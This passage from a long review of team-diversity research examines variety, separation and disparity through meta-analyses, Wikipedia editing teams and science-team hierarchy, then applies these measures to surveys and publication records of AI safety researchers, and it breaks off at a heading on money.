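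In the variety column, correlations range from 0.11 for professional function to −0.13 for race, a wider range than the gap between variety and separation in the meta-analysis by Wei and colleagues. For creative work, the correlation with variety rises to 0.18 for professional function and 0.23 for educational background, the largest positive correlations in Bell's results. Differences in race may add less task-relevant knowledge than differences in profession do, and may also divide the team.

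A defender of the typology could fairly argue that if the researchers expected race to divide people, they should have treated it as separation rather than variety, even though Blau's index is convenient for categories. If so, Wei and colleagues' figure of 0.07 may understate the benefit of real variety, because their coding followed the index. But the typology becomes harder to test if researchers can reclassify any harmful variety as separation after seeing the results, because no result could then count against the prediction that variety helps.

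Some of the apparent harm may also come from the people who judge the teams. In *Defying Conventional Wisdom*, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) found that ethnic diversity correlated at −0.14 with performance ratings but only −0.01 with objective measures of performance. Wallrich and colleagues likewise found that demographic diversity looked worse in ratings than in objective measures. A manager who expects a mixed team to struggle may give it a lower score for the same work.

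### Differences in values

Triana and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Team Deep-Level Diversity and Team Performance*, combined 94 studies of deep-level diversity, meaning differences in personality, values and culture that people can't see at a glance. Its average correlation with performance was −0.01. It correlated more strongly with conflict (0.14) and with good teamwork, such as communication and coordination (−0.13).

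Driskell and colleagues report that teams whose members differed more in their values tended to work together less well (a correlation of −0.26), while differences in personality and culture had almost no relationship with teamwork (0.03 for both). This means that, of two teams picked at random, the one whose members have more similar values works together better about 58 per cent of the time. Of these three attributes, values most clearly fit Harrison and Klein's idea of separation, so this is one of the best results for their theory.

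*A Meta-Analysis on the Contingency Model of Team Diversity, Conflict and Performance* (Liu, Che and Wei, 2014) combined 112 articles and found that deep-level differences were an important source of conflict, while visible ones did not significantly increase it. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues analysed 406 correlations from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity is associated with more social categorisation. Together, these results suggest that people sort each other by visible differences without necessarily quarrelling. The categorisation-elaboration model predicts this, since under that model, sorting is not harmful in itself.

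Differences in values could damage teamwork but hardly affect performance, partly because teamwork is imperfectly correlated with performance. Suppose that correlation is 0.30. If differences in values have a correlation of −0.26 with teamwork and affect performance only through it, their expected correlation with performance is −0.26 × 0.30, or about −0.08.

Deep-level differences may also bring benefits that offset the harm. *Team creativity/innovation in culturally diverse teams*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, found no relationship between visible differences and creativity. Driskell and colleagues list a correlation of 0.16 between deep-level differences and creativity from the same meta-analysis. This counts against the view that separation only does harm, though less so if people from different cultures differ in knowledge as well as in values. A single score for deep-level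 diversity can't distinguish the two.

### Power and status

*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies of hierarchy in 13,914 teams. Hierarchy is close to what Harrison and Klein mean by disparity, since it concerns differences in power and status between members. Hierarchy had a correlation of −0.08 with performance and −0.11 with viability, a team's capacity to keep working together.

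Hierarchy harmed team performance through conflict, as Harrison and Klein predicted. Researchers who defend hierarchy argue that it improves coordination because everyone knows who decides. Greer and colleagues did not find that better coordination improved performance overall, although hierarchy was more helpful when the task was ambiguous.

Hierarchy did more harm when members had different specialised skills. This supports Harrison and Klein's conjecture that disparity can prevent a team from using its variety. Hierarchy also did more harm when people's positions in it could change, perhaps because members can then fight over those positions. Greer and colleagues initially found that hierarchy did more harm when team membership changed too, but this result disappeared when they corrected a coding error.

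Meta-analysis has found no evidence that the form of a hierarchy changes its effect on team performance. Harrison and Klein's definition of disparity implies that teams should do worst when power is concentrated in one person, but such centralised hierarchies were not found to be more harmful than steep ones, which have large gaps in power between members. The data were thin, so the question remains open.

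It is also hard to tell cause from effect. A manager may take control of a team because it is failing, which would produce a negative correlation even if hierarchy did no harm.

Disparity has more favourable results in a newer study, *A meta-analysis of top management team compositional characteristics and corporate innovation* (Wei, Yang and Han, 2021), which examined variety, disparity and faultlines in Chinese companies. Driskell and colleagues list its correlations with innovation as 0.11 for variety and 0.08 for disparity in task-related attributes, and −0.09 and 0.01 in social attributes. This doesn't directly contradict Greer and colleagues, because disparity in compositional characteristics isn't necessarily disparity in power. It is another case in which the attribute seems to matter at least as much as the type of diversity.

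### Whether mixing the types explains the small effects

The average effects may be weak because researchers have combined types of diversity that have opposite effects, or because the effects on performance are small even when the types are analyzed separately.

There is good evidence that combining different kinds of diversity hides differences in their effects. Variety and separation had opposite signs in the meta-analysis by Wei and colleagues, and the results for tenure seemed to depend on the choice of index. The average for all deep-level differences also hid most of the harm that differences in values do to teamwork. Wallrich and colleagues attributed about 92 per cent of the variation in correlations to differences between correlations from the same sample, and less than 2 per cent to differences between samples. The same teams can therefore give very different results depending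 on which attribute or outcome a researcher looks at.

But mixing variety with separation can't account for most of the variation. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80 per cent of true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. If half of their correlations were for variety and averaged 0.07, and half were for separation and averaged −0.04, the difference between those averages would explain about 14 per cent of the variance. The rest would be among correlations of the same type.

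Sorting diversity by type also does not reveal large effects on performance. Variety has a correlation of 0.07 with performance, hierarchy −0.08 and variety of professional function 0.11. The correlations get close to 0.2 only for creative work. On present evidence, mixing the types hides the direction of some effects, but most of the effects are small even when the types are separated.

A meta-analysis of existing teams may still underestimate the harm of separation in a team like Team S. Teams with extreme separation may be rare because people leave them, as Schneider's theory predicts. If existing teams vary only half as much in separation as teams formed at random would, a correlation of 0.14 would shrink to 0.07.

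A correlation also measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. If performance is best at moderate separation and falls off equally on both sides, the correlation could be zero even though separation matters a great deal. Of the 534 English-language reports in the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, only 33 tested for a curve. Researchers who predicted a particular shape usually expected a peak at moderate diversity, and most of them found at least partial support for their predictions. But only one report tested properly whether performance falls after the peak or levels off. Some of the peaks may come from measuring variety with the SD.

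## What studies of working teams show about each type

Meta-analyses depend on the measures the original researchers chose. A researcher studying a single set of teams can measure several kinds of difference in the same people or score one attribute in several ways, and can also examine how the members work together.

### Three kinds of difference in the same workgroups

Jehn, Northcraft and Neale (1999) distinguished three kinds of difference in *Why Differences Make a Difference*, eight years before Harrison and Klein published their typology. They studied 92 workgroups at a household-goods moving company and looked at differences in information (such as education and job function), in values (what members thought the group's goals should be) and in social category (such as age and gender). In Harrison and Klein's terms, differences in information are variety and differences in values are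 separation, while differences in age and gender could be either.

Groups with more varied information performed better, partly because their members argued more about how to do the task. Members of groups with divided values were less satisfied, less committed and less inclined to stay. Varied information helped more when members had similar values, which fits the conjecture that separation stops a team from using its variety.

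Jehn and her co-authors found higher morale in teams with more social-category differences, the opposite of what similarity attraction predicts. They measured value differences by asking members how much their values differed, and an unrelated quarrel can inflate the answers.

### Political opponents on Wikipedia

Evidence from Wikipedia contradicts the prediction that separation harms teams. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science, treating the editors of each article as a team.

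The researchers placed every editor on a line from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), according to how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. Editors who had written little about either scored near zero. They measured a team's polarisation as the variance of its members' positions, which is the square of the SD and therefore an index of separation. They graded the articles with a program that predicts quality on a six-step scale, from "stub" to "featured article". It picks the right step about 63 per cent of the time and is within one step about 91 per cent of the time.

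More polarised teams had better articles in all three subject areas, even after Shi and colleagues controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Each extra unit of variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues or science.

The factor of 19 is for one unit of variance, which is the whole length of the index, from a team in complete agreement to a team with half its members at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If polarisation entered the regression on its original scale, a political team as mixed as that whole population would have about 1.12 times the odds of a uniform team (19^0.04). For science articles the factor is about 1.03. Given the meta-analyses, effects of that size are much less surprising than a factor of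 19.

The direction of the effect is still the opposite of what Harrison and Klein predicted. To see how political opponents worked together, Shi and colleagues analysed the talk pages where editors discuss changes to an article. The most polarised third of teams covered 5.6 per cent fewer topics than the least polarised third but used a 23.4 per cent wider vocabulary. They seem to have been arguing about a few contested questions in different terms. Polarised teams also debated at greater length and with less hostility, and they cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially those that require a neutral point of view and forbid original research.

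#### Why the harm may not have appeared

Wikipedia has only one article on each topic and no rival with a comparable readership. An editor who wants the public to read a different account of climate change has to get people who disagree to accept it. The two camps in Team S, by contrast, could run separate studies.

The rules probably help too. Editors can appeal to them when persuasion fails, and administrators can reverse changes, lock a page or ban someone. Shi and colleagues found that polarised teams used the rules more, but they had no comparison group without rules, so they couldn't measure how much difference the rules made. Debating in writing plausibly gives people time to cool down and lets others check a disputed source, but every team in the sample did it, so they couldn't measure its effect either.

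These teams were also very large, with political articles averaging nearly 80 editors, most of whom didn't have to share an office or like each other. Similarity attraction should matter less there than in a group of eight who meet every morning.

Balance seems to have mattered as well as distance. Articles whose editors leaned to one side on average had lower grades. In a survey, editors described especially bitter conflicts in which one person challenged a like-minded group, often ending in a ban. In theories of separation, an even split is the worst case, but on Wikipedia a lone dissenter may be worse off than a member of a large minority. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a qualitative comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats ideological division among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength.

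#### How strong a counterexample it is

Editors choose which articles to work on and can leave whenever they like. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that political opponents assigned to a team at random might do no better than like-minded people. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if well-written and prominent articles attract editors from both sides.

The study also provides little evidence about extreme separation, because few of the teams were anything like Team S. When Shi and colleagues tested for a curved relationship between polarisation and quality, they estimated that quality would peak at a level of polarisation above that of 95 per cent of the teams. Among the remaining 5 per cent, polarisation and quality had no significant relationship.

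The most serious doubt is about what the index measured. Among 28 American editors who named a party leaning in the survey, the political score correlated only 0.35 with that leaning. An editing history also reflects what people know. Someone who has written at length about the New Deal coalition and someone who has written about the market economy probably differ in knowledge as well as politics, so the teams that scored high on separation may also have had more variety. Shi and colleagues present the variance as a measure of cognitive diversity, which encourages this reading. Their study is good evidence that political opponents can work well together under Wikipedia's conditions, but weaker evidence that the distance between their opinions improved the articles.

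### Disciplines in research groups

More variety doesn't always help a team. Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, followed 549 research groups and compared their publications and citations before a project began with those five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or institutions.

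A simple equation helps to show what this means. For a group with n members and d disciplines, suppose that

output = a + bn + cd − e × n × d

An additional member then adds b − ed papers, and an additional discipline adds c − en. With invented values of b = 2, c = 2 and e = 0.25, a new member adds 1.75 papers to a group with one discipline but only 1 paper to a group with four. A new discipline adds 1 paper to a group of four people, adds nothing to a group of eight, and reduces the output of a group of twelve by 1 paper. If c were greater than 3, the extra discipline would still help the group of twelve. The finding therefore shows only that variety becomes less of an advantage as groups grow, not that varied groups produce less in total.

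Cummings and colleagues had expected this because differences can weaken members' identification with a group, and that identification matters more when there are many people to motivate and coordinate. If they are right, variety can cause the kind of social problems that Harrison and Klein associated with separation, which is consistent with the categorisation-elaboration model. But difficulty coordinating could produce the same result without weakening identification. An economist and a linguist, for example, have to explain their terms to each other, and a large group has many such pairs.

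The result for institutions is harder to interpret as variety, because people at five universities may all have the same training and find it difficult to meet. Comparing each group with its own earlier output accounts for the possibility that some groups were always more productive, but not the possibility that the large, mixed groups took on harder projects.

In *Diversity, Networks, and Innovation*, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023) measured the range of expertise in scientific teams from the text of members' earlier work. Each added member brought less new expertise than the one before, and the range levelled off at about eight people. A group that grows from eight to sixteen may therefore need much more coordination but gain very little expertise.

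In the same study, teams with a wider range of expertise produced more innovative work, judged by its success and by how unusual its combinations of ideas were. The result for success is more informative, because the result for unusual combinations is partly automatic. If people who have written about distant topics write a paper together and draw on what they know, the paper will combine distant topics.

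Other large studies of publications also find benefits, mostly in citations:

- Krammer and Dahlin (2024), in *An ivory tower of Babel?*, analysed more than 1.4 million management papers. Larger and more diverse teams received more citations, but there were drawbacks when teams became both very large and very mixed.
- *Diversity of expertise is key to scientific impact* covers 114,000 computer science papers and measures the authors' range of research fields in two ways. Both measures were associated with more citations over the next five years.

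Citation counts can overstate the benefits of variety, because a paper that draws on two fields has two sets of potential readers and could collect more citations than a single-field paper of the same quality. "Key" is therefore too strong a word for an association between variety and citations.

Variety is also easy to confuse with how unusual a team's members are for their field. Suppose that one in fifty researchers who study hospitals is a linguist. A team of eight linguists has an entropy of zero. But if we calculate each member's surprise value from the field's shares instead of the team's, it is ln 50, or 3.9, which is higher than Team V's entropy of 2.08. If teams like this one wrote the most original papers, that would be an argument for bringing in outsiders, but not necessarily for mixing disciplines.

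### Who leads in science teams

Several leading journals require authors to state who did what. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used these statements from 89,575 papers to study disparity. The same people tended to conceive, design and supervise the research and write the paper, and the study classed them as leaders. The other authors had supporting roles, such as collecting data or commenting on drafts. The "L ratio" is the share of authors who lead, so it is 1 in a completely flat team and 1/n in a team of n authors with a single leader.

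If leadership is the valued resource, and leaders share it equally while supporting authors have none, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus the L ratio.

Contribution statements are fairly recent, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the L ratio of 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. Flat teams were more likely to write papers in the top tenth for novelty, meaning that they linked topics that rarely appear together. Hierarchical, or "tall", teams more often developed existing ideas. Their papers received more citations within ten years, but papers from flat teams received more after twenty.

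Leaders published more when they worked in tall teams, while supporting authors published more in flat ones. This may help explain why tall teams persist even if they produce less original science, since leaders usually decide how to divide the work.

Because creative scientists might simply prefer flat teams, Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for team size, funding and career age, and the pattern remained. The preprint of *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* describes controls for the mean and standard deviation of career age, so the L ratio seems to capture something that differences in seniority don't.

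The same scientist can work on very different projects. A project to analyse thousands of tissue samples needs many people to do the analysis and few to plan it, and it might produce an unsurprising paper however the team divided the work. Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear.

The estimated L ratios are also rough. They correlate at 0.66 with the ratios from the contribution statements, so they account for about 44 per cent of the variation. The network classified authors partly by their careers, including past citations and publications, so some of the teams it labelled flat may just have been ones in which everyone had a strong record.

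This roughness could affect the trend over time. Xu and colleagues estimate that teams with an L ratio below 0.5 rose from 50 per cent of the total in 1950 to 70 per cent in 2015. The four journals in their data introduced contribution statements in 2003 or later, so for most of the period the trend depends on the network. *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses 150,817 papers with contribution statements, finds instead that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers. Both trends may be right if teams became taller over several decades and have recently begun to flatten.

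*Not Just Large* also measures leadership in two ways, and by either measure flat teams are less common in East Asia than in the world as a whole. It includes a warning that sharing intellectual leadership and sharing managerial leadership may affect innovation differently. A researcher therefore has to decide which kind of leadership is the valued resource before measuring disparity in it.

*When Does Educational Level Diversity Foster Team Creativity?* treats differences in level of education as disparity and finds that they were more likely to help creativity when a team's tasks varied and its membership was stable. This goes against the prediction that disparity harms teams, but the benefit may come partly from variety, since a doctoral graduate and a school leaver may differ in what they know as well as in their standing. The study's use of the coefficient of variation is another reason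 for caution.

### Unequal influence and a clear chain of influence

The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation don't measure who defers to whom. Bunderson, van der Vegt and colleagues (2016), in *Different views of hierarchy and why they matter*, argued that such indices miss the useful part of hierarchy. In one trauma team, the senior surgeon could overrule the fellow (a doctor in specialist training) and the fellow could overrule the resident, but never the reverse, so everyone knew who would settle a disagreement.

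Bunderson and colleagues call this property acyclicity, because influence never runs in a circle. They count the pairs in which at least one member influences the other, directly or through colleagues, and then the pairs in which influence runs both ways:

acyclicity = 1 − (two-way pairs / all connected pairs)

A team of six people, A to F, shows how this differs from inequality. In a chain, A influences B, B influences C, and so on down to F. If E influences A instead of F, influence among the first five members runs in a circle, with nobody at the top. The table compares these two patterns with three others. All the indices except acyclicity use the number of colleagues each member directly influences. Centralisation adds up how far each member falls short of the most influential one, then divides by the highest possible total.

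| Pattern of influence | Acyclicity | Centralisation | SD | CV | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chain from A to F | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Same chain, but E influences A instead of F | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Each member influences everyone below | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.71 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| One member influences the other five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| Three influence everyone, three influence nobody | 0.75 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

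Changing one link takes acyclicity from its maximum to zero but leaves every index of inequality the same, because five members still influence one colleague each and F still influences nobody. Acyclicity and disparity can also both be at their maximum, as they are in the team with one dominant member.

#### One set of ratings scored in three ways

Bunderson and colleagues collected data on 75 teams in 56 organisations. Only six of the teams worked in research or research support. Members rated how much influence each colleague had over them, and supervisors rated the team's performance. The researchers used the influence ratings to calculate acyclicity, centralisation (an index of disparity) and the SD (an index of separation, which they call steepness when members differ in power). The table shows how each measure correlated with performance, satisfaction and process conflict (disputes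 about who should do what).

| Measure of hierarchy | Process conflict | Performance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Centralisation | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| SD | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.13 |

Teams with a clear chain of influence had less conflict, and teams with unequal influence had more. Only three correlations with conflict are statistically significant, including these two.

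The choice between separation and disparity hardly mattered here, although it can reverse the order of teams in an invented example. Centralisation and the SD had a correlation of 0.81 and predicted almost the same amount of conflict. Their correlation was lower, at 0.63, across all 46,656 ways of assigning influence scores in a team of six. Many of the patterns that would distinguish the two measures seem to be less common in real teams.

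Task complexity made a bigger difference. Centralisation had almost no relationship with conflict when tasks were simple (a coefficient of 0.02) but a strong one when they were complex (0.43). Research is usually complex, so the second figure is probably more relevant to scientists.

The evidence about performance is weaker than the article's abstract suggests. Bunderson and colleagues conclude that acyclicity improves performance by reducing conflict, and they estimate this indirect effect at 0.16 for tasks of average complexity. But in the same model, acyclicity had a direct effect of −0.28, which was just short of significance but more than cancels the indirect gain. They suggest that a clear chain might also narrow constructive debate, in which case it could reduce conflict without improving performance.

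Bunderson and colleagues also collected all their data in one short period, so conflict may have led teams to centralise rather than the reverse. They counted "somewhat" and "to a large extent" as the same amount of influence, which hides some of the disparity they wanted to study. They also left supervisors out of the influence ratings, so the closest equivalent of Team D's professor may be missing from the data on many of the teams.

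#### What this means for the CV and the Gini

A researcher who measures status only with a coefficient of variation or a Gini coefficient may underestimate the harm of inequality. In this sample, teams with more centralised influence also tended to have a somewhat clearer chain of influence, or higher acyclicity (a correlation of 0.22), and the clearer chain reduced conflict. Holding acyclicity constant raises the association between centralisation and conflict from 0.24 to 0.32, as calculated from the published correlations. If centralisation and acyclicity were more strongly linked in another sample, the harm might not show up at all.

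Researchers need to ask members whom they defer to, because the chain of influence can't be calculated from salaries, grants or citations. These figures may not measure influence well either. Bunderson and colleagues note that teams with wide pay gaps did better in some studies, including some of professional sports teams, while researchers who measured influence more directly mostly found that disparity did harm. They suggest that members don't necessarily defer more to a highly paid teammate.

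A clear chain of influence is also different from a chain of communication. Bunderson and colleagues cite two studies in which teams did worse when information flowed in only one direction. They think teams may do best when everyone talks to everyone but it is clear who decides.

### Bad feeling and good work

Across these studies, Harrison and Klein's predictions about how members get on have been more accurate than their predictions about what teams produce. Divided values lowered morale in the moving company, and unequal influence went with more conflict in Bunderson's 75 teams. The Wikipedia editors complained about having to argue seemingly obvious points with stubborn opponents. Yet the editors' articles were better, and unequal influence was not correlated with supervisors' ratings of performance. People who dislike working together can apparently still do good work, at least when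 they have a shared product and some way to settle disputes.

The prediction that variety helps has the most support, although much of it comes from citation data. The advantage shrinks as research groups grow, which Harrison and Klein didn't predict. The science teams fit the prediction that disparity leads to less original work, but tall (more hierarchical) teams also gained more citations in the first decade, so a funder who judged projects after five years could easily conclude that they had done better.

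## What surveys and records show about AI safety researchers

None of these studies of working teams focused on AI safety research. Data on the field's researchers come from surveys, publication records and grant lists, which describe the field as a whole and rarely show who works with whom.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, 600 in technical work and 500 in other work. The count is based on a list of known organisations, and its compiler acknowledged missing some when readers named them. A survey of 100 people in the field could cover almost a tenth of it, but several of the best-known surveys mostly reached people outside it.

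### Beliefs about risk

To measure separation, we need the spread of people's answers, but surveys often publish only an average. Field also gives the standard deviation (SD) for nine statements that AI experts rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. The table shows five of the statements.

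| Statement | Mean, all | SD, all | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 2.98 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.39 | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
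| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 |

The standard deviations for all nine statements are between 1.03 and 1.32, well below the maximum of 2. An even split across the five answers would give 1.41. Opinions were therefore widely spread, but the experts did not form two groups at opposite extremes.

The standard deviation (SD) can't rule out that researchers still form two milder camps. If half of a group choose 2 and half choose 4, the SD is 1. It is also 1 if three quarters choose 3, an eighth choose 1 and an eighth choose 5, even though most people agree in that case. We need the share of people who chose each answer to tell these cases apart. On whether some AIs may deserve moral consideration, 57 per cent agreed, 21 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent were neutral, so there was no gap in the middle.

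Field's "tool" and "agent" views are clusters of statements, and they don't necessarily correspond to two groups of people. Experts who thought that catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that we can always turn AIs off. This correlation would appear even if experts ranged continuously from the least worried to the most worried.

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from seven people. Seven whole-number answers that average 1.29 must add up to nine, so on the off-switch statement either five people chose 1 and two chose 2, or six chose 1 and one chose 3. The SD is 0.45 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, compared with 1.32 for the whole sample. Attraction-selection-attrition would predict this narrower spread, since someone who trusts the off switch has less reason to join the field. But most of the safety researchers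 came from one fellowship in Cambridge, so they may not be typical.

#### Larger surveys of AI researchers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey's response rate was about 15 per cent.

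The median and mean limit what the distribution can look like. The standard deviation can't be smaller than the gap between them, so it was at least 11 percentage points. It could have been as high as 34, compared with a maximum of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. At least half of respondents gave an estimate of 5 per cent or less, and a minority gave much higher ones. No more than 30 per cent can have answered 50 per cent or higher, because the mean would otherwise exceed 16.2, so the researchers weren't evenly split between optimists and pessimists.

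The answer depends heavily on who is asked, and neither of the two groups described here shows what safety researchers believe. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 AI researchers and suggests that they mostly aren't concerned.

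The date of a survey matters too, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a 2018 publication to 2047 in the 2023 survey. When different people answer each time, we can't tell whether anyone has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by questioning the same experts repeatedly. It could also show whether separation falls because people come to agree or because dissenters leave.

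#### Surveys closer to the field

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people in the field. The survey has no response rate, because anyone who saw the post could reply, and it largely left out researchers who don't read the forum.

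These researchers were close together on some values and spread out on others. About 55 per cent were politically progressive and only four people were conservative. Most valued compassion highly and tradition little, but their views on liberty roughly followed a bell curve. Berg and colleagues released the anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate the standard deviation for each question.

Most of the researchers didn't expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see safety research and capabilities research as incompatible. Asking alignment researchers how divided their field is would therefore be a poor way to measure separation.

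O'Brien and colleagues studied beliefs about which research matters. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers on technical safety and security, and 53 took part (about 10 per cent). Respondents rated only the areas they knew well, from a list of 105. The area with the highest score for importance averaged 5 out of 5 with an SD of zero, but only three people rated it. Because specialists mostly rated their own areas, the survey can't show whether researchers in one area think work in another is worthless, which is the kind of division found in Team S.

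The subject of a disagreement may matter as much as its size. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses 7,477 pairwise comparisons to classify the points on which arguments about AI's existential risk diverge. Causal claims made up 37 per cent of the divergences but 29 per cent of all the premises. Forecasts made up 25 per cent of the divergences and 11 per cent of the premises, while value judgements made up about the same share of both, at 16 and 17 per cent. If safety researchers follow the same pattern, much of their separation is in beliefs about what will happen, and new evidence could reduce it.

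### Why signatures don't measure separation

Open letters attract more attention than surveys. In 2023, for example, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The number of signatures shows that many people endorsed the statement, but not how far apart researchers' views are.

Suppose 1,000 researchers in each of two fields rate a letter from 1 to 5, and everyone who chooses 4 or 5 signs it. In the first field, 300 choose 4 and 700 choose 3. In the second, 300 choose 5 and 700 choose 1. The letter gets 300 signatures in each field, but the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.46 in the first and 1.83 in the second.

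In practice we know even less, because we can't tell why someone didn't sign. They may disagree, they may never have seen the letter, or their employer may discourage signing. People who do sign may also disagree with each other. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. These total 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. Many people who think the risks are overstated could therefore sign a letter that only expressed concern.

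### How many disciplines the field has

Of the 53 people in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 43 gave their field. Of those 43, 36 (about 84 per cent) chose either "machine learning/AI" or "computer science/engineering", and 7 per cent chose policy. Blau's index for the group depends mostly on how we divide those 36 people into categories.

| How the 36 people in computing are classified | Blau's index |
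|---|---|
| One field | 0.29 |
| Two fields of 18 people | 0.64 |
| Six fields of 6 people | 0.87 |

The highest possible value is 0.64 if the survey's two computing categories are kept separate. The six-field version is hypothetical but defensible, since an expert in computer security and an expert in how neural networks learn may have little knowledge in common. Someone can therefore make the field look less varied by merging the computing fields, or more varied by splitting them. The survey also covered only technical research, so it left out most people whose main work is in law, policy or ethics.

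Blau's index is higher in a broader sample. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. 32 worked mainly on technical research, 26 on sociotechnical research (such as psychology and social science), 25 on governance and 10 on normative questions (such as philosophy). The index for this sample is 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four categories. The paper lists four kinds of technical research, and if the 32 technical researchers were divided evenly among them, the index would rise to 0.81.

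This sample probably overstates the variety in AI safety. Bo and colleagues included ethics researchers, recruited mainly through a conference that aims to bring disciplines together, and sought out people from underrepresented areas. They don't give a response rate, and more than 90 per cent of respondents worked in North America or Europe. The categories also describe people's current research, so a physicist who now trains language models counts as technical.

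The survey offers a rare comparison of beliefs across disciplines. Respondents rated how serious the risk was in four scenarios, including human extinction caused by AI, and their ratings for each scenario did not differ significantly between disciplines. With groups this small, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to assume that hiring from another discipline would bring in different beliefs about extinction.

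Other sources use cruder categories:

- By the estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. With 600 and 500 in 2025, Blau's index has risen from 0.38 to 0.50, the maximum for two categories.
- Silva found that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at mainstream AI conferences and the rest at three ethics conferences, which gives an index of 0.06. But the study covered only conferences, so a safety paper in a law or philosophy journal would not count.
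- Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Of these, 107 came from computer science and 20 from philosophy, for an index of about 0.58. Few people worked on AI safety then, so this is no baseline for the field.

Training programmes would be a good source, because they know what their applicants studied. *Applying to MATS*, a guide to a leading AI safety fellowship, mentions successful fellows from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies, but gives no shares. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists former fellows by highest degree: 40 per cent had a bachelor's, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a doctorate. Those shares give a Blau score of 0.64, but they describe levels of education, not subjects, so a group made up entirely of computer scientists could have the same score.

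### Variety in the field and in its teams

A field can have a high Blau score even if every team in it is uniform. If the 93 people in the survey by Bo and colleagues worked only with others in their own category, each team would score zero, but the field would still score 0.72. Technical researchers reported collaborating across areas less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

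Co-authorship gives more direct evidence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by whether they used terms from AI safety, AI ethics or both. About 45 per cent were purely about safety, 46 per cent purely about ethics and 9 per cent mixed. The paper also examined who had written together, and concluded that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community.

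The 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates the divide. The shares for safety researchers and ethics researchers alone were 73.5 and 68.2 per cent, so it can't be an average of the two. It may also count pairs of authors who both work across the divide. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics authors could reach each other in five steps, where each step connects two people who have written a paper together. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent. The gap is real but moderate. The analysis leaves out the 78 per cent of authors who had only one paper, as well as company reports and preprints.

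It is also unclear which type of diversity this divide represents. Safety and ethics researchers use different methods, which is variety. But some ethics researchers also think that attention to extinction draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already harming. This disagreement is separation. A paper with authors from both communities could bring together different knowledge, opposed views, or both.

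### Money

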